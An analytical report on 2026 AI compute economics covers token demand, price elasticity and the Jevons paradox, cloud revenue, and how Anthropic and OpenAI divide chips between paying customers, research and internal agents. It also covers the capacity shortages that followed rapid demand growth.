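The published counts include only T. In most current models, c is about two operations per weight used to process a token, so a model that uses 200 billion weights per token needs about ten times as much calculation for each token as one that uses 20 billion. Customers also move between large and small models. The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger* (2026) reports heavy demand for Google's smaller Flash models.

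Better software raises e. Microsoft got 40% more output from the models that its Copilot assistants use most, according to MarketBeat's *Microsoft Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). The same chips can then process 40% more tokens, or about 29% fewer chips can process the same number of tokens.

Reasoning models and agents increase the number of tokens per task. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and an agent may reread long files at every step. Token counts can therefore grow much faster than the number of tasks. The need for chips also rises, but not always in proportion, because a provider can save the results for text that a model has already processed and reuse them with much less computation.

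The same number of tokens could be served by fleets of very different sizes. At the yearly cost and break-even price in Kingsley's model of an inference site, an accelerator must produce about 550 tokens a second. At that rate, Google's API traffic in October 2026 would need nearly a million accelerators. With smaller models and heavy reuse of saved results, each accelerator might process ten times as many tokens, so fewer than 100,000 would be enough.

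### Cloud revenue

Most companies that rent AI chips or use AI models through the cloud pay Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft's Azure or Google Cloud. In the third quarter of 2026, sales grew from a year earlier by 39% to $46.0 billion at AWS, 48% to $33.2 billion at Azure and 103% to $30.7 billion at Google Cloud, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). The research firm Synergy estimates that the whole cloud market grew by 55% to $167.7 billion and that AI-specific services made up around a third of it, which would be about $56 billion.

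The companies' figures do not show precisely how much of their cloud growth comes from each source. Microsoft does not disclose how much of Azure's growth comes from AI or how much revenue OpenAI brings in, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI success is more about getting intense* (2026). Google Cloud's sales include TPUs sold to other data center operators, so part of its growth comes from selling hardware rather than from cloud use.

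Some cloud revenue comes from AI developers paying companies that have invested in them. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, and Google about $23 billion. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure reached $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Even if all of that spending had gone to cloud companies, it would be only 6% of the cloud market, but 18% of the AI-specific part.

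OpenAI may account for a similar amount. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), an AI-assisted article on a German news site, claims that OpenAI paid Microsoft, one of its main investors, $10 billion in the quarter. The figure is unconfirmed, but if it is right and all the money counts as Azure sales, OpenAI provided about 30% of Azure's revenue. Together, OpenAI's and Anthropic's payments would then equal more than a third of the AI-specific market.

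Where developers get the money they pay for computing power matters more than whether the company they pay is also an investor. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on $17 billion of revenue, so its customers covered about 97% of its operating costs. OpenAI reportedly lost $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue, so its customers covered less than half. Most of what Anthropic pays for computing power therefore reflects current customer demand, while much of what OpenAI pays reflects investors' expectations of future demand.

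Adding cloud revenue to developers' revenue would count some demand twice. Anthropic spends about 59 cents of each dollar it receives from firms on computing power and infrastructure, and much of that becomes revenue for cloud companies. Some of Anthropic's customers are AI developers that use Claude's output to train competing models. Anthropic tries to limit this practice, called distillation, and has not disclosed how much revenue it brings in.

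### Revenue, use and the stock of chips

Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that by January 2026 the world's stock of AI chips had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s, which are older Nvidia accelerators. The estimate is based on earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' figures. It counts chips sold or delivered, so it can include some that don't yet have a building or electricity.

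*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data, reports that capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval: 2.7 to 4.1). Epoch AI also estimates that capacity tripled during 2025. Working backward from these figures gives about 5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.5 million at the end of 2023.

The table lists this stock alongside the other measures. Anthropic's run rates up to May 2026 come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), except the October 2025 figure, which comes from Inc. Russia. An asterisk marks figures that come from unnamed sources or are calculated from such figures.

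| Date | OpenAI run rate | Anthropic run rate | OpenAI weekly users | Google API tokens per minute | Chip stock, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | – | $0.09 billion (January 2024) | – | – | About 1.5 million |
| End of 2024 | About $5.5 billion | $1 billion | – | – | About 5 million |
| June 2025 | $10 billion | – | Over 500 million | – | – |
| October 2025 | – | Nearly $7 billion | Over 800 million | 7 billion | – |
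| End of 2025 | $21.4 billion* | $9 billion | – | – | Over 15 million |
| February 2026 | Over $25 billion* | $14 billion | – | – | – |
| May 2026 | – | Over $47 billion | – | – | – |
| July–August 2026 | Over $40 billion* | – | Over 1 billion | 22 billion | – |
| September–October 2026 | About $50 billion* | $71 billion, then $81 billion | – | Nearly 32 billion | – |
| November 2026 | About $50 billion* | – | Nearly 1.2 billion* | – | – |

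The number of users has tracked the stock of AI chips least closely. It grew by about half between October 2025 and November 2026, while the chip stock would have more than tripled in a year if it had kept to its trend. Google's token count has tracked the chip stock more closely, rising about 4.5-fold in the year to October. But this could easily be a coincidence, because the count covers only one company's API and the amount of computation per token changes.

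OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and its revenue run rate grew at nearly the same pace. Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its computing costs. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue was 13 times that of a year earlier, while its spending on computing and infrastructure was 4.3 times that of a year earlier. Higher prices per unit of computing, busier chips and a larger share of chips serving customers could all produce that gap.

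The world's stock of AI chips grew rapidly before cloud revenue did. Google Cloud's sales grew by 35% in the year to the third quarter of 2024, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*, and by 34% in the following year, even as the chip stock was tripling. Sales then doubled in the year after that. Cloud companies sell much besides AI, so their total revenue hides some of the earlier growth in AI revenue. Cloud revenue is still relevant because the five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

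OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue run rate was about $1,300 per H100 equivalent in the world at the end of 2024 and $2,000 a year later. If the chip stock has kept growing on trend, the figure was about $3,300 in September 2026. The two companies' sales have therefore grown faster than the chip stock since 2024, but they are still too small to explain its size. Even if one accelerator in Kingsley's model, which costs about $27,000 a year, does the work of three H100s, their revenue would pay for only about a third of the stock. The rest depends on other income, such as advertising, or on money from investors.

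Chip deliveries also raise revenue when customers are waiting for capacity. In the first quarter of 2026, Azure's sales beat Microsoft's expectations because new capacity became available earlier in the quarter than planned, according to MarketBeat. In October, Microsoft still had more demand than it could supply, as Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom* reports. Under those conditions, revenue would rise with the number of chips even if cloud companies ignored current sales when ordering them.

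## What falling prices do to the demand for capacity

Customers used far more tokens in 2026 without spending proportionally more, because the average price of a token fell. Whether cheaper tokens lead to more chips depends on how much they increase use and why the price fell.

### Price elasticity and the Jevons paradox

Price elasticity is the percentage by which use rises when price falls by one percent. If P is the price of a token and Q is the number of tokens sold, spending S is

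S = P × Q

With a constant elasticity ε, Q is proportional to P^(−ε), so spending is proportional to P^(1 − ε). A price cut therefore raises spending only if ε is greater than one. The table shows the effect of halving the price.

| Elasticity | Tokens sold | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as many | Falls by 29% |
| 1 | Twice as many | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times as many | Rises by 15% |
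| 2 | Four times as many | Doubles |

For large changes, dividing one percentage by the other gives a misleading answer. If the price falls by 20% and use rises by 24%, the ratio is 1.2, yet spending drops slightly, since 0.80 × 1.24 is 0.99. A safer formula uses logarithms:

ε = ln(Q₂/Q₁) / ln(P₁/P₂)

On this measure, the break-even point is exactly one for a price change of any size.

The Jevons paradox is named after William Stanley Jevons, an English economist who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Each job would need less coal, but people would find so many new uses for the cheaper power that total coal use would rise. In AI, chips correspond to coal. If better software lets each chip produce twice as many tokens and the price per token halves, demand for chips rises only if token use more than doubles, which again requires an elasticity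 above one.

Business writers usually use the paradox in a slightly different sense, to mean that total spending on AI rises as tokens get cheaper. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that the cost of tokens halved during 2025 while use grew by 450%. On those figures, spending would have risen to 2.75 times its earlier level, and the apparent price elasticity of demand would be about 2.5.

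The same article claims that spending had doubled since late 2025, based on the Token Expenditure Index from the data company Silicon Data. But the index tracks an average price per million tokens, not total spending, as Salas explains in *LLM Token Expenditure Index*. Its rise meant that buyers were paying more per token, perhaps because they had moved to better models.

### OpenRouter's falling ratio

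OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can buy tokens from hundreds of models through one account. From the start of 2026 to late November, its token volume grew 44-fold and spending grew 7.6-fold, according to UDN's *難怪Anthropic本周跌破發行價 支持AI成長展望的經濟理論已失靈* (2026), which relays a MarketWatch report on an OpenRouter blog post. These figures imply that the average price per token fell by about 83%, and that the apparent price elasticity of demand over the whole period was about 2.2.

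OpenRouter's own quarterly figures fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 so far in the fourth. If OpenRouter calculates them by dividing percentages, the latest figure is consistent with flat spending, as in the example of the 20% price cut.

These ratios combine buyers' response to price with the effects of other changes. In 2026 the models also improved, new customers arrived and developers found new uses. If the true elasticity were exactly one, the price fall would have multiplied use by 5.8, and the other changes would have multiplied it by a further 7.6 to produce the 44-fold increase. All the growth in spending would then have come from the other changes.

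Some of those changes also lowered the average price. *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, by OpenRouter's head of insights, Walker, reports that AI agents overtook people as the main source of OpenRouter's tokens on 6 February 2026. More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from saved prompts, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). Reusing saved text cuts the cost of input tokens by about 90%, according to the data company YipitData. If 85% of tokens became that much cheaper, the average price would fall by about three quarters even if list prices stayed the same. Growth in agent use can therefore be a cause of a lower average price rather than a result of it.

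The fall in OpenRouter's ratio from 5.5 to 1.2 could mean that buyers became less sensitive to price, or that demand was growing more slowly for other reasons. In the first case, further price cuts would increase use, and therefore the need for capacity, by less than before. In the second, price cuts would have the same effect as before, but better models and new customers would add less to demand.

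OpenRouter is also a small part of the market. Walker's figures for late September, 164 trillion tokens a week at an average of $0.14 per million, imply sales of about $23 million a week, or $1.2 billion a year. That is about 1% of the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they probably respond to prices more than most buyers do.

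### Isolating the effect of price

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tried to separate the effect of price from that of better models. Several providers often serve the same model on OpenRouter. When one changes its price from one day to the next, the model stays the same, so a change in that provider's sales is more likely to come from the price. The researchers found an elasticity just above one for each combination of model and provider.

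Demand is probably less elastic across the whole market than for a single provider, because a provider that cuts its price takes customers from others serving the same model, which adds nothing to total use. The researchers therefore think that price cuts across the market are unlikely to increase use enough to make up for the lost revenue in the short run.

The paper calls its estimate preliminary and does not fully rule out that demand also affects prices. If providers charge more on busy days, for example, the method would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Because the estimate relies on daily changes, it also misses slower responses, such as a firm deciding to build a product that would have been too expensive a year earlier. The long-run elasticity could be considerably higher, and it matters more for data centers, which take years to build.

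During 2025, customers seem to have spent much of what they saved from falling prices on better models. Demirer and colleagues report that the price of performance that was state of the art in 2023 had fallen roughly a thousandfold. Yet the average price paid per token stayed about the same over the year. The large drop in OpenRouter's average price in 2026 suggests that upgrading no longer kept pace with falling prices.

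Discounts in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. OpenAI launched three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna, on 9 July. Terra and Luna were half price on OpenRouter from 27 July to 14 August, and OpenAI also cut the list prices of both on 30 July. Sol stayed at full price, so its use gives some idea of how use of the other two would have grown without discounts. The token figures come from OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. The last two columns are calculated from them, using the full discounts that applied from 30 July.

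| Model | Price cut | Daily tokens | Daily spending | Elasticity, adjusted for Sol's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times as many | 2.2 times as much | About 1.8 |
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times as many | 1.4 times as much | About 1.1 |
| Sol | None | 1.11 times as many | 1.11 times as much | – |

Both discounts raised spending on the discounted models, but these elasticities also overstate the response of the whole market. Terra and Luna's share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, and about three quarters of that gain came from other companies' models. Some buyers may also have moved to OpenRouter from OpenAI's own service, because OpenRouter's 50% discount came on top of OpenAI's list-price cuts.

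Some of those rivals still sold more tokens than before, so a loss of share does not prove that the discounts created no new use. The end of the OpenRouter discount shows how difficult it is to isolate the effect of price. The prices of Terra and Luna doubled, yet their daily token use over the next six days averaged 1.38 times its level during the discount. Only about 32% of the customers kept using the two models. OpenRouter later attributed the higher volume mainly to "a few whales", or very heavy users. Growth in the projects of a handful of customers had outweighed the response of thousands of others to the higher price.

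### The spending plateau of autumn 2026

Ramp, a corporate card company, tracks payments by more than 70,000 US businesses. The average price they paid for a million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in early September, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. By mid-November, the average was $0.45 for OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Freedom Bunker's *It’s Very Clear In The Data* (2026). Silicon Data's price index had also fallen by October, as Phillips (2026) reports in *The AI boom has a new complication*, though no single index covers the whole market.

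Ramp customers' spending on tokens rose 42% in July but only 1.5% in August and September combined. In October, it rose 1.65% while the average price fell 21%. Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, said in an interview released on 18 November that "over the last two months, Jevons paradox broke". He suggested that models had become good enough for many office tasks, so businesses gained little from paying for smarter ones. He also thought new models could reverse the change.

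Ramp's October figures imply that customers bought about 29% more tokens than in September, so the apparent elasticity was close to one. Businesses were still responding strongly to lower prices, or at least using more tokens for other reasons, but the increase no longer raised total spending much. If they had bought the same number of tokens as in September, spending would have fallen by 21%.

Agents were supposed to prevent such a plateau by working around the clock without waiting for people. If they did, token use should be spread more evenly over the week than ordinary business activity. Ramp's economists found that Sunday's share of token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its share of card transactions. Most agents still seem to start work only when an employee asks them to. This fits OpenRouter's finding that agents use most tokens,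 since that finding includes agents started by employees.

The plateau also depends on which dates are compared. Spending rose 8.9% between 23 September and 23 October, according to UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*. In the week ending 15 November, it was 12% higher than a month earlier, with use up 27% and prices down 11%. That gives an apparent elasticity of about 2, well above the value of 1 at which spending stays flat as prices fall.

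A small group of customers dominates Ramp's totals. Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026) describes most of them as technology firms backed by venture capital. *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian, put the median top-1% firm's spending in July at $7,400 per employee. Ramp later raised that estimate to nearly $8,000 as more transactions came in, and by October it had raised it to $9,873. This revision of a third is much larger than the monthly changes that prompted claims that the paradox had broken, although it concerns spending per employee rather than total spending.

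Seasonal effects may explain part of the slowdown, since many engineers take holidays in August. Ramp also has a commercial interest in the subject, because in July it launched a tool that helps companies control their AI spending (Ramp, 2026). Anthropic's run rate rose by about 14% in October, so Ramp's customers were not representative of Anthropic's sales.

### Why prices fell, and how many chips the world needs

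Flat spending does not settle how many chips customers need. Let k be the number of chips needed for each token served in a year, u the yearly cost of a chip, and m the markup, which is the price of a token divided by the cost of serving it. The price is then m × u × k, and the number of chips needed, N, is Q × k. Combining these gives

N = S / (m × u)

If spending is flat and the cost per chip is constant, the number of chips depends only on the markup. In each row below, the price halves and use doubles, so spending stays the same.

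| Why the price halved | Chips per token | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers accept thinner margins | Unchanged | Twice as many |
| Serving costs half as much, and sellers pass on the whole saving | Half | Same number |
| Serving costs a quarter as much, and sellers keep part of the saving | A quarter | Half as many |
| Customers move to smaller models with the same markup | Half | Same number |
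| Customers move to smaller models with a thinner markup | Three quarters | 1.5 times as many |

Prices fell in 2026 partly because companies accepted thinner margins. OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for business customers, and Anthropic disclosed that price cuts had reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million. OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80%, but the investor Tunguz asks in *There's not enough AI* whether it did so to win market share or because serving had become cheaper. If the cut came out of OpenAI's margin, each token still needs as many chips as before.

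Customers were also moving to cheaper models. On Ramp, the most advanced models' share of tokens fell from 53% in early August to 45% in September. Kharazian told Fortune that some firms had made cheaper models the default for their staff (Roytburg, *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, 2026). Prices differ so much between models that these choices can change the average price considerably. In April, businesses paid 7 cents per million tokens for GPT-5-nano and $1.42 for GPT-5.5, according to Ramp's *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?*.

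Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for about 60% of tokens on OpenRouter in September but only 26% of spending. A token from a closed model therefore cost about four times as much on average. At those prices, raising the open-weight share of tokens from 30% to 60% would lower the average price by about 30%, even if no seller cut its prices. The effect on demand for chips is harder to calculate, because part of the price difference probably reflects higher markups on closed models rather than the computation they need.

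Prompt caching, which reuses earlier processing of repeated text, is the clearest example of cheaper serving. One Ramp customer, the investment platform AngelList, found that it had been losing $10,000 a month by not using it. Such savings are one reason token counts overstate the need for hardware.

These relationships give a rough range for growth in the number of chips needed. If neither the markup nor the cost of a chip changed, the number of chips serving Ramp's customers grew by about 2% in October, in line with spending. If the number of chips per token stayed the same, it grew by 29%, in line with use. For OpenRouter in 2026, the same assumptions give a 7.6-fold to 44-fold increase, though the upper end is implausible because it leaves out any gains from caching and smaller models. Growth could also be below these ranges if serving costs fell faster than prices.

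A greater need for chips does not necessarily produce the money to buy them. When prices fall because sellers accept thinner margins, chips can be in constant use and still earn too little to repay their cost. The investment bank Goldman Sachs warned in September that use would have to grow faster than prices fell for investment to keep rising. Yet the heads of Amazon and Google described capacity as short that summer, while token prices were falling. If investors reacted to flat spending by ordering fewer chips, such a shortage would last longer and sellers would have less reason to keep cutting prices.

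## How much of the fleet serves paying customers

Token sales directly determine only how many chips a company needs to serve its customers. A developer also needs chips to train models, run experiments and operate AI agents for its own staff. At Anthropic, these other uses take up most of the computing budget.

### Anthropic's division of computing power

Anthropic's IPO filing lists $8.95 billion in spending on computing and infrastructure for the first half of 2026, and $2.38 billion in cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimated how the rest of the spending divides between free access and the company's own work.

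| Use | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Filed |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion (at most 44%) | $2.38 billion (at most 27%) | Filed amounts, calculated shares |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.12 billion (5%) | At most $0.64 billion (7%) | Estimated |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $1.20 billion (51%) | At least $5.93 billion (66%) | Estimated |

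The serving shares are maximums because cost of revenue can include expenses other than computing. They are also shares of spending, and Anthropic uses several types of chip at different prices, so customers could be using somewhat more or less than 27% of its computing power.

Revenue grew 14-fold between the two periods, while the cost of serving customers grew only 2.3-fold. Of the $6.6 billion Anthropic added to its half-yearly computing bill, about a fifth went to serving paying customers and roughly 70% to training, research and internal use. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, based on press reports, fits this trend. It put Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference, making inference about 40% of the total.

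The 27% share may already be out of date. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI. About $5 billion of the quarter's spending paid for short-term capacity to meet unexpected demand. If all of that capacity served customers, at least half of the quarter's spending went to serving them.

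### OpenAI and free users

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, of which about $2 billion went to inference and the rest to research and training. The inference spending, a little under 30% of the total, includes the cost of serving people who used ChatGPT for free.

*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that the journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public and that the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, nearly half of which it paid to Microsoft. The reported figures do not separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of research, and the payments to Microsoft can't be used as a measure of either. But revenue covered only 38% of total costs, so even if OpenAI had spent all of it on serving customers, it would have needed about $21 billion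 from elsewhere for the rest of its work.

More than 90% of ChatGPT's weekly users do not pay. Their share of its computing power is smaller, because paying users tend to use the service more heavily. Free users account for about 35% of the total if a paying user needs 20 times as much computing power as a free user, and about 68% if a paying user needs only five times as much. Anthropic has a smaller free service, which costs it at most 27 cents for every dollar it spends serving paying customers.

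A developer can earn money from free users by showing them advertisements or persuading some of them to subscribe. Free use still weakens the link between revenue and adoption, since people can come to depend on a service without paying for it. A developer could also tighten usage limits to quickly reclaim the capacity that free users take up.

### One pool of chips

Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. It sends capacity wherever it will be most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that the company has consistently been short of capacity for customers.

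Anthropic kept about two thirds of its computing budget for its own work while it was turning away business. In the first half of 2026, it earned an average of $6.84 in revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers. An extra dollar would probably have brought in less, because Anthropic might have had to cut prices to attract more use. But a company that cared only about this year's profit would have used many more of its chips to serve customers. Anthropic's managers evidently thought research was worth giving up a lot of immediate income.

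OpenAI moved chips in the other direction in March 2025, when people rushed to ChatGPT to make pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and the service gained a million users in one hour. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had borrowed computing power from its research division and delayed new features, according to UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over* (2026). However, a shared pool doesn't always prevent outages. Anthropic had five major outages in March 2026 as use of Claude surged, according to the same newsletter.

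Switching from training to inference takes time. The operator first has to save and stop the training run, then fit the model's weights into the accelerators' memory, along with working data for every request. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes. Accelerators with 200 gigabytes each would have to work in groups of at least five to hold it, and in larger groups to serve many users. A cluster that is short of memory can therefore run fewer copies of the model than its computing speed would allow.

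Networking makes it harder to switch chips from inference to training than the reverse, because scattered inference sites may lack the fast links that training needs. Inference can run on a training cluster but leaves some of the expensive networking unused.

Location matters for some kinds of inference. A distant data center delays each reply, which is a nuisance in a spoken conversation but hardly affects an agent that works alone for an hour. Some customers also require their data to stay in a particular country. The type of chip can matter more. Anthropic runs Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and engineers have to adapt a model's software to each. If they have already done so, a switch probably takes hours or days; otherwise, it could take weeks or longer.

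### Inference without customers

Some of the chips that companies count as training capacity run inference. In reinforcement learning, a model uses inference to write many attempts at each problem in a large set. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, while training on it takes about six. Generation can still use more chip time, because chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If chips reach 10% of their peak speed when generating text and 40% when training on it, each token needs 2/0.10 = 20 units of chip time for generation and 6/0.40 = 15 for training, so generation takes 57% of the total. That share is higher if the company discards some attempts without training on them. The company could give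 the model copies generating this text other work without moving any chips, since the chips are already set up for inference.

AI developers also use their own models for everyday work. In September 2026, Anthropic reported running about 30,000 agents at once on one internal platform, or between five and six for each of its roughly 5,300 employees. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code that month, according to Financial Express. The agent count is only a rough guide to how much computing power Anthropic's agents use, because an agent uses almost none while it waits for a test to finish, and the company may run other agents elsewhere.

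These agents have no paying customers, and Anthropic records internal use under research and development. Counting only the inference that customers buy would therefore leave out tens of thousands of running copies at one company.

### Research spending and expected revenue

Demand could still control research spending indirectly, if investors fund research because they expect it to produce revenue later. Some of Anthropic's research reaches customers quickly. The company told investors that a task cost about 40% less with Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, than with Opus 5. It attributed the saving to a lower price and better efficiency, and said that its margins had not fallen.

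Other research has a much more distant payoff. thezvi interprets Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI do the research that produces better AI. On this reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Rijo reports that the company also warned investors it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Fear of losing future customers could justify almost any amount of research, so if that research counted as demand, there would be little limit on the fleet's size.

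Shareholders also have little power to make Anthropic cut its research. Because it is a public benefit corporation, it must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the founders control will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so other shareholders can't outvote the founders on those matters. Disappointed shareholders can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money.

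Anthropic could get through a short slump in demand without new money, but not a long one. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That would pay for about 12 years of training, research and internal use at the pace of early 2026. But Anthropic has promised its suppliers about $70 billion over the next year and more after that. If its revenue stopped completely, those payments would use up the money in less than two years.

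A fall in expected sales would be the best test of why developers spend so much on research. If they cut research roughly in line with their forecasts, expected revenue would be the better explanation. If they took chips away from profitable customers to protect research, they would more likely have reasons other than revenue. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five large developers use for research, training and inference, and a series of such estimates could show how they responded.

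Even then, a developer might protect its research because it expected much larger sales later. Its internal plans would help show whether it did, especially if they listed the products, dates and revenue that would justify the spending. It would be hard to say a company was following demand if its managers repeatedly missed those targets and still raised the research budget, or if it kept its best models for itself year after year. The evidence so far comes almost entirely from a boom, when spending would rise under either explanation.

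### The potential fleet

Let s be the share of a company's computing power that serves paying customers, and w the share of the rest that it can use for other inference. Its potential inference capacity, as a multiple of the part customers pay for, is

1 + w × (1 − s) / s

The table applies this to Anthropic, treating shares of spending as shares of computing power.

| Period | Share serving paying customers | Multiple if half the rest can switch | Multiple if all the rest can switch |
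|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 44% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| First half of 2026 | 27% | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Third quarter of 2026, if customers' share rose to half | 50% | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The multiple for the whole world is probably lower than Anthropic's was in early 2026. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. These shares are based on the chips each developer uses rather than owns, so chips Google rents to Anthropic, for example, do not count toward Google's own AI work (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*).

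The share of the remaining computing power that serves paying customers is much less certain. Suppose the five developers use 45% of the world's AI computing power and devote 30% of that to paying customers, while everyone else devotes 50% to 90% of theirs. Customers would then pay for 41% to 63% of the world's total. If the whole total could run inference, the potential fleet would be about 1.6 to 2.4 times the part that customers pay for.

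A company can gain from switching chips to inference only once. After that, running more copies requires more chips or more efficient software. The highest multiple in the table, 3.7, equals only about 13 months of growth in the world's AI computing capacity, which has multiplied by 3.3 each year since 2022. But a company could achieve much of that gain within days or weeks, without finding any new customers.

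## What happens when abilities jump faster than the fleet can grow

A developer can release a better model in a day, because release mostly means copying new weights onto chips that ran the old ones. Any capacity it orders in response may take 12 to 18 months to arrive. On release day, therefore, the developer has a fleet that it sized using earlier forecasts of demand. If the new model attracts far more use than expected, or needs far more computing power, the developer has to ration its capacity.

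### Why the delay is hard to shorten

Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's buildout that a lack of financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in the leading developers' computing power. Construction and electricity are harder to speed up. In April 2026, the head of the cloud company Vultr said that data centers took a long time to build and that buyers had already claimed all the power available through the end of the year, according to *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by the Hindustan Times.

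A developer could avoid shortages by ordering far more capacity than it expects to need, but a surplus can do more damage than a shortage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that if a company buys for tenfold yearly growth and gets fivefold growth, or gets the expected growth a year late, "then you go bankrupt" (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). A company that orders too little loses sales and annoys customers, but it usually survives.

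Anthropic now tries to shorten the wait by ordering data center space and chips separately. Under an arrangement called Anthropic Direct, it secures the space early and commits to chips only when its needs are "more certain," according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The building may then already be available if demand jumps. If demand falls short, Anthropic must still pay for an empty building but avoids buying the chips, which are usually more expensive.

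### Anthropic's shortage in 2026

Anthropic began 2026 with a revenue run rate of $9 billion. By April, it had passed $30 billion, largely because customers were using AI agents for programming and other long tasks. At a developer conference on 6 May, Dario Amodei said that revenue and use had grown at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter, while the company had planned for anything from slight to tenfold growth. "And so that is the reason we have had difficulties with compute," he said (transcript in CEOInterviews, *Dario Amodei on company growth*).

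The gap was smaller than those two numbers suggest. If demand grows by a factor of a per year and capacity by a factor of p, and the two start out equal, then after t years demand is

(a / p)^t

times capacity. With a = 80, p = 10 and t = 0.25, demand is about 1.7 times capacity at the end of the quarter. It would have reached eight times capacity only if the same growth had continued all year. Deccan Herald's *Anthropic’s CEO says it could grow by 80 times this year* raised that possibility, but growth slowed. By the end of October, the run rate was about nine times its level at the start of the year, close to the top of the range Anthropic had planned for. Much of the shortage came from growth arriving early in the year, before the capacity meant to serve it.

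Customers first noticed the shortage as outages, which became common from mid-February. Anthropic's API worked 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, so it was down for nearly 23 hours. At the 99.99% that software companies typically promise, it would have been down for about 13 minutes. David Hsu, head of the software company Retool, preferred Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model but switched his company's agent to an OpenAI model because of the outages.

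In late March, Anthropic also began limiting how many tokens users could consume between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. One programmer who had not reached a limit in weeks complained of reaching one in about 45 minutes. Such limits shift some work to quieter hours, when chips might otherwise be idle, and prevent the rest from being done.

On the day of Amodei's remarks, Anthropic announced that it would rent all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The deal would provide more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, drawing over 300 megawatts, within the month. Anthropic immediately doubled the five-hour usage limits on its programming tool, Claude Code, for paying subscribers. It also ended the peak-hour restriction for the Pro and Max plans and raised the API limits for its Opus models.

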